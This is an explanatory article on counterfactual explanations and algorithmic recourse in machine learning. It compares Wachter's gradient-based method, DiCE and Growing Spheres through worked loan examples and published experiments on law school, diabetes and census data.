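# Counterfactual explanations and algorithmic recourse: Wachter's method, DiCE and Growing Spheres compared

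## What a counterfactual explanation is and when it becomes recourse

A counterfactual explanation describes how a case would have had to differ for an automated decision to come out another way. Researchers use these explanations for individual decisions by models that are too complicated to describe in full, and their usual example is lending. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced the term in machine learning in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. The explanation pairs the facts behind the actual decision with the changed facts that would have led to the other one, and leaves everything else about the applicant the same.

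A model is a function that takes a person's features, such as income, age or number of open loans, and returns a decision, or a score that a threshold turns into a decision. The person's actual feature values are the input. Each possible combination of values is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The model divides this space into regions of approval and refusal, and the surface where they meet is the decision boundary. A counterfactual is a changed version of the input for which the model returns a different decision.

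*Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) uses the example of a loan model with two features, annual salary and bank balance. The model approves an application when salary plus five times the balance reaches $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank scores 75,000 + 5 × 25,000 = 200,000, which is 25,000 short. Another $25,000 of salary would get her approved, and so would another $5,000 in the bank, since each dollar of balance counts five times. A combination would also work, such as $10,000 more salary and $3,000 more savings (10,000 + 5 × 3,000 = 25,000).

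### The smallest change that flips the decision

Even this toy model has infinitely many counterfactuals for one applicant, so a generator (an algorithm that finds them) needs a rule for choosing. The usual rule is to take the nearest. Wachter and colleagues borrowed the idea from philosophers, David Lewis above all, who analysed "if it had been so" statements by asking what holds in the closest possible world. Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, a review of 39 papers that propose generators, write the problem in this form:

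minimise d(x, x′) over x′, subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the input, x′ the changed version, f the model, y′ the decision the person wants and d a measure of distance. Karimi and colleagues add an optional condition that x′ must belong to a set of plausible cases.

Three distances recur in the literature. The L0 distance counts the features that differ. The L1 distance adds up the sizes of the differences, and the L2 distance is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Applied to the loan applicant, with every amount in dollars, they give:

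| Change | L0 | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary +25,000 | 1 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Balance +5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Salary +962, balance +4,808 | 2 | 5,770 | 4,903 |

Under L1, the nearest counterfactual is the extra $5,000 in the bank. Under L2, it is the mixture in the last row, because squaring makes one large difference count for more than the same amount spread over several features. Under L0, a raise and more savings are equally near.

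In these figures, a dollar of salary counts the same as a dollar in the bank, which is debatable. The two single changes are much closer in percentage terms, at 33% more salary and 20% more balance. Wachter and colleagues divide each difference by the feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how much it varies in the data, and such rescaling can reverse the order of the two changes. Whoever chooses the distance may therefore also decide whether the applicant is told about her savings or her salary.

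### What makes a counterfactual a good one

Researchers judge generators by several qualities, including nearness, though the names vary from paper to paper. The most basic is validity, which means that the model gives the changed case the decision the person wants. Because a search can end on a case that doesn't get that decision, researchers also use "validity" for the share of inputs on which a generator succeeds.

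Proximity is closeness to the input under the chosen distance. Verma and colleagues give the example of Alice, who could get her mortgage with $10,000 more income. An extra $50,000 would also work, but it is a worse explanation because it is farther from her current income than necessary. Sparsity is how few features change, measured by the L0 count. Short explanations are easier to follow, and one change is usually easier to work on than several. Proximity and sparsity can conflict. In the last row of the table, the nearest point under L2 changes both features to shorten the distance by less than $100.

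A counterfactual is plausible if it resembles cases that occur in the data. Verma and colleagues draw two routes across a decision boundary, a short one that ends far from any training data and a longer one that stays among the data. A generator that minimises only distance will follow the short route, even if no real applicant has the combination of values at its end.

A counterfactual is actionable if the person can carry out the change it describes. A plausible counterfactual may not be actionable. For example, an applicant ten years younger with the same income is plausible, but the real applicant can't become younger. Age at application and race are immutable features. In *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019) add conditionally immutable features, such as holding a doctorate, which a person can acquire but not give back.

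### Understanding, contesting and changing a decision

How much each quality matters depends on what the counterfactual is for. Wachter and colleagues name three aims: to help a person understand a decision, to give them grounds to contest it, and to show them what to change to get a better result next time.

A counterfactual can help a person understand a decision without a description of the inside of the model, because it concerns only the outside facts on which the decision depended. Wachter and colleagues had in mind networks with more than ten million parameters. A common alternative is to fit a simple model, often a straight line, to the real one near the input, but this can mislead badly. In Wachter and colleagues' one-feature illustration, a person wants a score of −10 or lower. The line that matches the score curve at her present value predicts such a score at a feature value of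 −2.5, where the true score is 91.5. The counterfactual is at 2.15, where the model gives the score she wants. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) make the more general point in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* that a counterfactual is always true of the model, because it comes with the model's own output on the changed input.

A counterfactual explanation describes the model at only one point, though, and a person can easily read too much into it. The loan applicant who learns that she would have got the loan with $5,000 more in the bank learns nothing about how much her salary counted. Wachter and colleagues similarly warn that, under the distances they use, a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the decision was independent of it.

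Plausibility may matter little for this purpose. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues developed the Growing Spheres generator to gain insight into the classifier rather than the reality behind it, and they accept that some generated cases may be absurd (*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, 2017).

A counterfactual explanation can show a person which facts to check when she wants to contest a decision. An institution may hold tens of thousands of entries about her. If the counterfactual changes her bank balance, she can compare that entry with her own statements. If the bank recorded $25,000 and the true figure is $30,000, she has grounds to contest the decision. The counterfactual can also change an immutable feature, such as her date of birth, because that too may have been recorded wrongly. Wachter and colleagues rely on this use to defend changing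 features without regard to how they affect one another, arguing that it is sensible to treat recording errors as independent.

Changing one's circumstances in order to change the decision is a different matter, and only this use is recourse. Ustun and colleagues define recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model by altering inputs that are within her control. Their formulation searches over actions instead of points:

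minimise cost(a; x) over a in A(x), subject to f(x + a) = y′

A(x) is the set of actions open to a person with features x, and the cost measures how hard each action is for her. If no action in A(x) flips the decision, she has no recourse, even if the feature space contains many counterfactuals. The loan applicant whose employer has frozen all salaries can still save. If she can't save either, she can't act on either of her one-feature counterfactuals, though both are still valid.

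The model also has to be the same one when she reapplies. Wachter and colleagues described counterfactuals as limited "advice", best suited to models that change little or that the institution freezes for the individual. They suggested that a lender could agree by contract to honour a counterfactual for a set period. Karimi and colleagues object that a counterfactual gives a person a target but not the steps to reach it, and that acting on one feature can change others, which the difference between x′ and x leaves out.

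Many newer generators let the user restrict which features may change, and Verma and colleagues observe that this has blurred the difference between counterfactual explanations and recourse. The distinction is still worth keeping, because a counterfactual can be a good explanation but useless as advice.

### Earlier work and the relation to adversarial examples

Researchers were searching for minimal changes before these were called counterfactual explanations. Laugel and colleagues liken their problem to inverse classification, the task of altering a case so that a classifier puts it in a different class, on which Mannino and Koushik published in 2000. In 2014 Martens and Provost, in *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, explained why a model puts a document in a category by finding a minimal set of words whose removal changes the category. For one web page that a model had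 classed as adult content, the set had six words. One was "welcome", which makes sense because such sites often greet visitors with a request to confirm their age. Wachter and colleagues considered this the closest machine-learning work to their own, but removing words does not carry over easily to quantities like income.

*A budget-constrained inverse classification framework for smooth classifiers* (Lash, Lin and colleagues, 2016) came closer to recourse. Its method looks for the change that most reduces the probability of a bad outcome within a fixed budget of effort, whereas a nearest counterfactual is the smallest change that reaches a given decision. For one patient, the method's recommendations cut the predicted risk of cardiovascular disease from 32% to 3%. The method also separates features that nobody can change, such as age, from those a person can change directly, such as diet,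 and those that change as a consequence, such as blood glucose. The basic optimisation problem that Wachter and colleagues published a year later makes none of these distinctions.

Research on adversarial examples solves nearly the same problem as counterfactual explanation, but for a different purpose. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets it wrong. In one well-known case, an image classifier mistook a 3-D-printed turtle for a rifle. In *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, Freiesleben (2020) writes the searches for both as a single objective, staying close to the original input while moving the model's output towards a chosen target.

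Opinions differ on what, if anything, separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial perturbations. Wachter and colleagues called the adversarial perturbation "a counterfactual by a different name" but said the two differ in practice. Attacks tend to make small changes to many features, whereas an explanation should change few, and the altered images seem to lie slightly outside the space of real images. Browne and Swift, in *Semantics and explanation* (2020), regard the two as formally equivalent and attribute the difference to what the features mean. A person can make sense of a changed income, but not of scattered changes to pixel values.

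Freiesleben disagrees, and imagines a classifier that is right about every input that has a right answer. It still has counterfactuals, for instance a 9 that looks much like a given 3, but it has no adversarial examples, because it makes no mistakes. So an adversarial example must be misclassified, while a counterfactual need not be. Freiesleben adds a lesser difference, which is that distance matters more for counterfactuals. An attack still works if a nearer one exists, but a counterfactual farther away than necessary can include an irrelevant change, say of gender, that the person then mistakes for a cause.

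The thought experiment shows that the concepts differ, but it is less useful for deciding whether a particular case is a counterfactual explanation or an adversarial example, since real models make mistakes and nobody knows at the time of a loan decision whether the applicant would have repaid. The algorithms also overlap considerably. *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples* (Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues, 2021) identifies conditions under which popular methods from the two fields are equivalent, and derives upper bounds on the distance between their solutions.

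Freiesleben's loan example shows why this matters for advice. Suppose a lending model rewards pet ownership, and an applicant gets her loan by declaring two more pets than she has. Her altered form is valid and sparse, and probably very near the original, but her ability to repay hasn't changed. The general optimisation problem has no term that would rule out this change.

Wachter's method and DiCE, by Mothilal and colleagues, both search using the model's gradients (the rates at which its output changes with each feature). Wachter's method looks for one point near the input, while DiCE looks for a varied set of points. Growing Spheres does not need gradients. It samples points at increasing distances from the input and runs the model on each until one gets a different decision.

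## How Wachter's method minimises a loss by gradient descent

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, until a measure of error on the training data is as small as possible. Wachter and colleagues use the same machinery on a finished model, but they hold the weights fixed and adjust the input. They look for the changed input x′ that solves

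min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this loss, f(x′) is the model's score for the changed input x′, before a threshold turns it into a yes or no, and y′ is the score the person wants. The first term is the squared gap between these scores, which is zero only when f(x′) is exactly y′. The second term is the distance between x′ and the actual input x, and λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. In Karimi and colleagues' loan example, the applicant's score is −25,000, measured from the approval threshold, and her target is 0.

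The maximisation over λ turns the condition f(x′) = y′ into a penalty. If f(x′) differs from y′ at all, raising λ increases the total loss without limit, so the solution is the nearest input that meets the condition exactly. A computer can't work with an unlimited λ, so Wachter and colleagues solve for x′ at one value, raise λ and solve again, until f(x′) is close enough to y′.

### Measuring distance in median absolute deviations

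The formula leaves the distance open. As a first choice, to be refined for the task, Wachter and colleagues suggest the L1 distance with each feature's difference divided by its median absolute deviation (MAD):

MAD of feature k = median over people of |value of k − median of k|

d(x, x′) = sum over features k of |x_k − x′_k| / MAD_k

Take five people with salaries of $40,000, $55,000, $60,000, $80,000 and $300,000. The median is $60,000, and the distances from it are $20,000, $5,000, $0, $20,000 and $240,000. The median of those distances, $20,000, is the median absolute deviation (MAD). The standard deviation is about $97,000, nearly all of it due to the one high earner. Wachter and colleagues say they prefer the MAD because it is robust to outliers.

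Suppose the MAD in the lender's data is 20,000 for salary and 3,000 for balance. Raising the applicant's salary by $25,000 gives a distance of 25,000 / 20,000 = 1.25, and raising her bank balance by $5,000 gives 5,000 / 3,000 = 1.67, so the nearest counterfactual changes her salary. If bank balances were more spread out, with a MAD of 10,000, the balance change would have a distance of only 0.5 and would be the nearest. The two distances are equal when the balance MAD is 4,000. The nearest counterfactual can therefore change while the applicant and the model stay the same, because the MAD depends on the other people in the data.

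Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, call such scaling "somewhat arbitrary" for the person who has to act on the result. In their example, $5,000 of income is equivalent to a year on the job when scaled by one lender's data, but $10,000 is when scaled by a competitor's, so the two lenders may give the same applicant different explanations. They would rather measure a change by the money, effort or time it takes, though they concede that this varies between people and that applicants may struggle to state it. The objection seems right where the aim is recourse, because balances can vary widely when some customers are rich, and that doesn't make saving any easier for this applicant.

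The formula also fails for features that take only the values 0 and 1. At least half of the people share the more common value, so the median distance from the median is zero, and dividing by it gives any change an infinite distance. Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, points this out and substitutes a rescaled standard deviation for such features. The experiments in the original paper, which Russell co-wrote, let a 0/1 feature change under the MAD-weighted distance, so they must have scaled it in some other way.

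### Why the L1 distance changes few features

With the first pair of MADs, raising the applicant's salary by one MAD adds 20,000 to her score, and raising her balance by one MAD adds 5 × 3,000 = 15,000. Either change adds 1 to the distance. Under L1, each further MAD adds the same distance however far the feature has already moved, so the smallest total distance comes from changing only the salary and leaving the balance as it is.

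A squared distance spreads the change over both features, as L2 did in the earlier comparison, because the first small step in either feature adds almost nothing to the distance. With the same MADs as the scale, the nearest point under squared distance has $16,000 more salary and $1,800 more in the bank (16,000 + 5 × 1,800 = 25,000).

The argument is exact only when the score is linear in the features. In a nonlinear model, the effect of one feature can weaken as that feature changes, and a second feature then becomes worth changing too.

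### The search

Wachter and colleagues searched for x′ with Adam, a widely used form of gradient descent that adapts its step size for each variable. They report that any optimiser able to train the model worked about equally well. At each step, the program calculates how the objective would change with each feature of x′, then adjusts all the features slightly to lower the objective.

The loan example is simple enough to solve by hand, with all amounts in thousands of dollars and the MADs at 20 and 3. Raising λ then has this effect:

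| λ | Suggested raise | Score still missing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | none | 25,000 |
| 0.01 | $22,500 | 2,500 |
| 0.1 | $24,750 | 250 |
| 1 | $24,975 | 25 |

At the lowest λ, the penalty for being 25,000 short is too small to cause any movement. After that, each tenfold increase in λ cuts the remaining gap to a tenth, but no finite value closes it. The same follows from a formula that Pawelczyk and colleagues derive for linear scores and squared L2 distance. The method therefore has to accept a result that is close enough to the target, and somebody has to choose the tolerance. Starting with an enormous λ isn't a good solution, because the objective then becomes what Russell describes as a deep, narrow valley around the decision boundary, which is hard to descend reliably.

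When the model is a neural network, the search can also settle in a local minimum, a point with a lower loss than those around it but not the lowest overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore start several runs from different random values of x′ and keep the best result. They suggest the other minima can serve as alternatives, which would help, for example, an applicant who can save but can't get a raise.

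Russell notes that for a linear model the objective is convex (bowl-shaped) at every λ and has a single minimum, so every restart ends in the same place. The loan applicant would see the salary route each time and never learn about the balance route, which is also a good counterfactual.

### The law school experiment

Wachter and colleagues first tried the method on a reduced version of a law school dataset. Fairness researchers use this data because models trained on it tend to be biased against black students. The network predicts students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), their score on the LSAT entrance exam and their race, which is coded 0 for white and 1 for black. It has two hidden layers of 20 units each between its input and output, and it predicts grades on a scale where 0 is the average student. For each of five students, Wachter and colleagues asked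 what would have to change for the predicted score to be 0.

With plain squared distance and race free to vary, the search returned meaningless race values. One white student's counterfactual had a race of 0.9 and another's −1.0, and the two black students ended at −0.3 and −0.4. The directions are still informative. The search moved race towards black to lower an above-average prediction to 0, and towards white and beyond to raise a below-average one.

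Capping race between 0 and 1, as work on adversarial examples usually does with features, would prevent negative values but still allow fractions. Wachter and colleagues instead ran the search twice, with race held at 0 and then at 1, and kept the nearer result. The table gives GPA and LSAT under the three distances they compared. Race is white in all of these final counterfactuals.

| Student | Predicted score | Actual GPA / LSAT | Squared distance | Squared, scaled by standard deviation | L1, scaled by MAD |
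|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white | 0.17 | 3.1 / 39.0 | 1.5 / 38.4 | 3.0 / 34.0 | 3.1 / 34.0 |
| 2, white | 0.54 | 3.7 / 48.0 | −1.6 / 45.9 | 3.5 / 33.1 | 3.7 / 32.4 |
| 3, black | −0.77 | 3.3 / 28.0 | 5.3 / 28.9 | 3.4 / 33.4 | 3.3 / 33.5 |
| 4, black | −0.83 | 2.4 / 28.5 | 4.8 / 29.4 | 2.6 / 35.7 | 2.4 / 35.8 |
| 5, white | −0.57 | 2.7 / 18.3 | 8.4 / 20.6 | 2.9 / 34.1 | 2.7 / 34.9 |

Without scaling, one point of GPA adds as much to the distance as one point on the LSAT, although GPAs cover a much smaller range. The search therefore mostly changes GPA and produces impossible values such as 8.4 and −1.6. Scaling by the standard deviation keeps GPA within 0.2 of its actual value. The MAD-weighted L1 distance leaves GPA unchanged, so Wachter and colleagues can state each result in one short sentence. For example, student 5 would have an average predicted score with an LSAT of 34.9. Students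 3 and 4 would have average predicted scores if they were white and had LSATs of 33.5 and 35.8 respectively.

Students 1 and 2 already have above-average predictions, so their sentences describe how to do worse. The black students can't act on theirs. The run that held race at 1 searched for the LSAT score that would be enough for a black student. Student 3 would need to know that score before retaking the exam, but keeping only the nearer result discards it.

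### Detecting dependence on race

The sentences for students 3 and 4 are still evidence that the model depends on race. If the model ignored race, changing race back to its actual value would shorten the distance without changing the predicted score, so the counterfactual couldn't have been the nearest one. This reasoning holds only if the search found the nearest counterfactual.

A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part in the decision, because the nearest counterfactual is only one of many. The final sentences for the three white students mention only the LSAT, yet the first set of runs had changed race for all three. Asher, Paul and Russell (2020) give a starker example in *Fair and Adequate Explanations*. A bank tells a woman who earns €50,000 that she would have got her loan if she earned €100,000. That is true, but it may also be true that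 a man earning €50,000 would have got it. Barocas and colleagues warn that by favouring features that are easy to change, counterfactuals can lead people to believe that a decision was within their control when it depended largely on race.

The choice of distance makes this worse, because a developer who wants to hide a bias can make changes to race count as a large distance. *PreCoF* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2023) changes only the sensitive feature, or a combination such as race and gender, and checks whether the decision flips. It doesn't search for a nearest point, so no distance setting can hide a bias from this test. But it misses cases like student 3, for whom being white would not have changed the decision without the higher LSAT score.

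Neither approach catches a model that isn't given the sensitive feature but relies on something correlated with it. To detect such models, Goethals and colleagues compare how often changing a given feature would reverse an unfavourable decision for members of each group. In their toy example, a model fails every pupil who attends a certain school or has a low IQ. Changing the school would let all four girls who failed pass, but only one of the three boys who failed, so the school puts girls at a disadvantage even though the model doesn't use gender.

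Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistics to uncover systematic bias better than explanations of single decisions. Later researchers have combined the two by counting counterfactuals. *Counterfactual Explanations for Support Vector Machine Models* (2022) uses the law school data to predict who will pass the bar exam. Among the 884 students predicted to fail, the counterfactuals changed race to white in about 6.2% more cases than to other races. *ReasonX* (2026) applies a similar check to age, race, sex and pairs of these, and finds that one decision tree depends on them more than a second tree does, which was built to imitate a more complex model.

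### The diabetes experiment and the trouble with an exact target

In their second experiment, Wachter and colleagues trained a similar network to predict whether women of Pima heritage were at risk of diabetes, using eight features that included age, body mass index and number of pregnancies. The network outputs a risk score between 0 and 1, and the target was 0.5. They used the MAD-weighted L1 distance and limited every feature to the range found in the training data. These limits rule out values like a GPA of 8.4 but still allow odd combinations of ordinary values.

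Wachter et al. print three of the results. The first woman would have a score of 0.51 if her two-hour serum insulin level were 154.3, and the second would have the same score at 169.5. The third would need both a plasma glucose concentration of 158.3 and an insulin level of 160.5. The method treats glucose and insulin as if they could vary independently, and Wachter et al. defend this simplification. They compare the counterfactuals to the way doctors talk about risk factors, except that the counterfactuals take a patient's other characteristics into account.

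All three scores are 0.51, although the target was 0.5. The difference hardly matters for describing the model, but if 0.5 is the threshold for a high-risk label, a woman who starts above it is still labelled high-risk at 0.51. The table of λ values shows how this can happen. When the target is exactly on the decision boundary, the search approaches it from the side where it started and stops slightly short.

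Moving the target deeper into the favourable region fixes this but requires a larger change. Mothilal and colleagues object that a valid counterfactual only has to cross the threshold, whereas a loss that measures the distance to an output of 0 or 1 encourages large changes. Suppose the lender converts the applicant's score s into a probability of repayment, 1 / (1 + e^(−s/10,000)), and approves at 0.5. A target of 0.5 requires a raise of $25,000, while a target of 0.99 requires a raise of about $71,000. A target of 0.55, which requires a raise of about $27,000, would be a sensible compromise here, but the right margin depends on how steep the model is near the boundary.

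The squared loss also penalises going past the target, which no applicant would mind. Suppose the lender's score also includes 30,000 points for owning a home. Buying one would take the applicant 5,000 points over the threshold, and the penalty would be the same as for being 5,000 points short. At a large λ, the lowest-loss counterfactual that includes a home therefore also cuts her salary by $5,000, which brings her score to 0.

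Russell avoids this by requiring only that the score reach the favourable side of the boundary, since switching a yes-or-no feature can move a case past the boundary instead of just up to it. This version is for linear models and uses an integer-programming solver instead of gradient descent. As another remedy, *Evaluating Counterfactual Explanation Methods on Incomplete Inputs* (2026) uses a version of Wachter's method that keeps gradient descent but stops as soon as the point has crossed the boundary by a chosen margin.

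## How DiCE finds a varied set of counterfactuals

Restarting Wachter's search can produce several counterfactuals, but nothing in its loss makes them differ, so they could all involve a raise for the loan applicant. Mothilal and colleagues designed DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations) to search for k counterfactuals together and penalise sets whose members are too alike.

Mothilal and colleagues argue for offering several counterfactuals because a lender may not know which changes an applicant can make. A single counterfactual might involve changing her house rent, which is useless if she is tied to a lease. A list of different changes is more likely to include one she can make. They also cite studies of search engines and recommender systems, which found that users benefit from varied results. They had no such evidence for counterfactuals, and they say a long list might make choosing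 harder.

Russell's integer-programming method could already produce a varied set of counterfactuals, but only for linear models. DiCE's loss works for any model with a yes-or-no decision and usable gradients, including neural networks.

### One loss for the whole set

DiCE minimises this loss over all the counterfactuals c_1, …, c_k at once:

(1/k) Σ yloss(f(c_i), y′) + (λ1/k) Σ d(c_i, x) − λ2 det(K)

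The first term measures how far each counterfactual is from getting the desired decision, and the second measures its distance from the input. Wachter's loss has a version of both. The third term, which Wachter's loss lacks, uses det(K), the determinant of a k × k matrix of similarities, K_ij = 1/(1 + d(c_i, c_j)). The determinant is larger when the counterfactuals are farther apart, and DiCE subtracts it, so a more varied set has a lower loss.

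For the first term, Mothilal and colleagues use a hinge loss instead of a squared one:

yloss = max(0, 1 − z × logit(f(c)))

The logit is the model's raw output before conversion to a probability p, and it equals log(p/(1 − p)). The sign z is 1 if the person wants a decision of 1, and −1 if she wants a 0. For someone who wants a 1, the loss is 1 at a probability of 0.5 and 0.59 at a probability of 0.6. It reaches zero when the logit is 1, at a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, and stays at zero for higher probabilities. A counterfactual with a probability of 0.6 is therefore valid but still has a nonzero loss, so the search usually continues some way past the decision boundary.

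In the loan example, the logit is the lender's score divided by 10,000, so the hinge loss reaches zero at a score of 10,000. DiCE would therefore recommend a raise of $35,000, although $25,000 is enough for approval. If the logit were the score divided by 1,000, the margin would add only $1,000 to the raise.

This term doesn't penalize going beyond the margin. When buying a home put the applicant 5,000 points over the threshold, Wachter's squared loss was lowest if she also took a $5,000 pay cut. Under the hinge loss, the same purchase leaves her 5,000 points short of the margin, so the counterfactual adds a $5,000 raise. The raise is more than she needs to cross the threshold, but the counterfactual no longer includes a pay cut.

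### How the determinant spreads the counterfactuals out

For two counterfactuals at a distance d from each other, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)²:

| Distance between the two | det(K) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.94 |
| 9 | 0.99 |

Most of the increase in the determinant comes from the first unit of distance between counterfactuals. The determinant can't exceed 1, so DiCE can't lower its loss indefinitely by choosing ever more extreme values.

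Mothilal and colleagues set λ1 to 0.5 and λ2 to 1. With these weights and k = 2, moving one counterfactual away from both the input and its partner adds 0.25 to the loss per unit of distance, while the determinant term lowers the loss by 2/(1 + d)³ per unit, where d is the distance between the two counterfactuals. These rates are equal at d = 1. Spreading the pair further raises the loss overall, so the counterfactuals end up farther apart only if they have to be to get the desired decision.

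The loan applicant's case shows how the terms combine. The MADs are again $20,000 for salary and $3,000 for balance, and DiCE averages the scaled differences over the two features. All the counterfactuals below reach the margin, so their hinge loss is zero.

| Pair of counterfactuals | λ1 × mean distance | det(K) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35,000 raise, twice | 0.44 | 0 | 0.44 |
| $35,000 raise; $45,000 raise | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
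| $35,000 raise; $7,000 more in the bank | 0.51 | 0.89 | −0.38 |

The last pair has the lowest loss by a wide margin, so the applicant now learns that saving would also work. The determinant depends only on distance, so it counts the two raises of different sizes in the middle row as partly varied, even though neither helps someone who can't get a raise.

With three or more counterfactuals, the determinant is zero whenever any two are identical, no matter how far away the others are. The average distance between pairs can still be large in that case, because one distant counterfactual raises it. Mothilal and colleagues took the idea of using a determinant from determinantal point processes, a family of probability models for choosing varied subsets.

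### From the loss to a usable list

Categorical features such as occupation have no natural scale, so DiCE counts a difference of 1 if the category has changed and 0 if it hasn't. It averages these differences separately from those of the continuous features, and applies MAD scaling only to the continuous ones. Mothilal and colleagues considered distances based on how common each category is, but the number of people who hold a degree is a poor guide to how hard it is to get one. Their own rule has a similar weakness, since changing the purpose of a loan counts as much as earning a doctorate. They would ideally let users set the weight of each feature.

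Gradient descent also requires values that can change gradually, so DiCE uses one-hot encoding, which gives every category its own 0/1 column. During the search, these columns can take any value between 0 and 1, and a penalty keeps the sum of each feature's columns close to 1. A feature can still end up split between categories, such as 0.6 "married" and 0.4 "single", so DiCE picks the category with the highest value at the end.

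The search uses Adam, as Wachter and colleagues did, and runs for at most 5,000 steps. It stops earlier if the loss has settled and the counterfactuals are valid. Mothilal and colleagues start from random points. The PyTorch version published by InterpretML, an open-source project, starts near the input by default and shifts each counterfactual slightly from the one before. The starting points must differ because identical ones would get identical updates and never separate. InterpretML's version also tests validity on rounded copies, since rounding a category can reverse the decision. If the final set fails, it uses the best fully valid set from earlier in the run, if there was one.

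DiCE uses the same weights for every input, whereas Wachter's method raises λ separately for each one. Mothilal and colleagues chose the weights by grid search. They thought it would be problematic to give different users explanations made with different settings.

The loss has no term for sparsity, so DiCE removes small, unnecessary changes after the search. It restores continuous features to their original values one at a time, as long as the new decision holds. It restores a feature only if the change is below a limit, which is either the feature's MAD or the tenth percentile of its deviations from the median, whichever is lower. Suppose the search ends with a $34,000 raise and $200 more in the bank, and the raise alone is enough for approval. DiCE drops the $200 if it is under the limit. Restoring values uses up some of the margin that the hinge loss created.

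Users can restrict the search by setting a range for a feature, such as an income of no more than $200,000, or by listing the features that may change. With such a list, DiCE holds all other features at their original values.

### Results on four datasets

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 inputs from each of four datasets:

- Adult-Income, from the 1994 US census, where the model predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000
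- LendingClub, where it predicts whether a borrower will repay a loan from an online lender
- German-Credit, on credit risk at a bank
- COMPAS, where it predicts whether a bail applicant will reoffend within two years

The models were small neural networks with 5 to 20 features. For comparison, Mothilal and colleagues ran both a Wachter-style search from k random starting points and DiCE with λ2 set to 0.

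Almost all of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid on all four datasets, for every k up to 10. The alternatives also did well at k = 1 but fell behind as k rose. On COMPAS, which has only one continuous feature, most of the ten counterfactuals from the random restarts were duplicates or invalid. Mothilal and colleagues count only unique counterfactuals as valid, so the comparison partly measures diversity and doesn't show that random restarts often fail to reverse a decision.

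DiCE's counterfactuals were also more varied. The largest difference was on LendingClub, where at k = 10 the diversity of the continuous features was up to eleven times that of the alternatives. DiCE's counterfactuals were also farther from the input, as one would expect from a loss that rewards distance between counterfactuals. The experiment can't be used to tell whether an applicant would accept that extra distance for more variety.

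On linear models, DiCE again produced more valid and more varied counterfactuals than Russell's method. On Adult-Income and LendingClub, DiCE's counterfactuals were also closer to the input and changed fewer features, despite being more varied.

One set from Adult-Income gives a better idea of what users would see. The input is a single woman of 22 who finished high school and works 45 hours a week in a private-sector service job. The model predicts an income of $50,000 or less. DiCE, after restoring small changes, found four ways to get the higher prediction:

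| | Education | Work | Hours | Age | Marital status | Sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Master's | – | – | 65 | Married | Male |
| 2 | Doctorate | Self-employed | – | 34 | – | – |
| 3 | – | White-collar | 33 | 47 | Married | – |
| 4 | Professional school | – | 57 | – | Married | – |

The four counterfactuals are varied, but none is much use as advice. Each changes three or four features, and three of the four include getting married, probably because married people in the data earn more. Mothilal and colleagues expect users to review a first set like this, rule out the features they can't change and search again.

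A varied set of counterfactuals can be more useful to someone checking the model for bias. For a black woman who the COMPAS model predicted would reoffend, one of the four counterfactuals changed only her race, to white. Another removed one of her ten prior offences and reduced the charge to a misdemeanour. Variety makes a dependence on race less likely to go unnoticed, but the set may still not include a counterfactual that changes race.

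### A nearest-neighbour model as a stand-in for a user

A person might also use the counterfactuals to guess how the model treats other cases. Mothilal and colleagues tested this with a nearest-neighbour classifier in place of people. The classifier gives each new case the decision of the most similar example it has, and its only examples were the input and DiCE's counterfactuals. The researchers then drew 1,000 random points at a time from around the input and checked how often the classifier's decisions matched the real model's.

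The baseline was LIME, run with 5,000 samples. LIME is a popular method that approximates the model near the input with a linear one. The score was F1, which combines the share of points assigned to the desired class that belong there with the share of points belonging there that the classifier finds. On Adult-Income, with k = 4 and points within half a MAD, F1 was 0.44 for DiCE's counterfactuals and 0.19 for LIME. DiCE also scored higher in most other settings. The main exception was LendingClub at k = 10, where it missed many points in the desired class.

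An F1 of 0.44 is still low. More importantly, the random restarts and DiCE without its determinant did about as well as full DiCE on every dataset but LendingClub. Two counterfactuals were nearly enough for the nearest-neighbour classifier. The test therefore supports showing people a few counterfactuals, but gives little reason to think they have to be varied.

Mothilal, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations*, also compared DiCE with LIME by counting how often DiCE's counterfactuals change each feature. On German-Credit, with four counterfactuals per input, the two features DiCE changed most for 98% of the inputs were the number of existing credits and the number of dependants, which LIME ranked only 13th and 18th out of 20. The researchers think DiCE measures whether changing a feature can reverse the decision, while LIME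 measures how much the feature contributes to the decision as it stands. The features on DiCE's list may not be the ones that counted most against the user.

### Degrees without the years to earn them

In the fourth counterfactual in the table, the woman has finished professional school but is still 22. DiCE changes each feature independently, so it does not account for the time it takes to earn a degree.

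Mothilal and colleagues measured how often counterfactuals on Adult-Income were infeasible, using two rules: nobody can gain a higher degree without getting older, and nobody can lose a degree. Nearly 80% of the counterfactuals changed the level of education, and over a third of those broke a rule, mostly by adding a degree without raising the person's age. Among people who already had a master's, doctorate or professional degree, almost half of the changes in education were infeasible.

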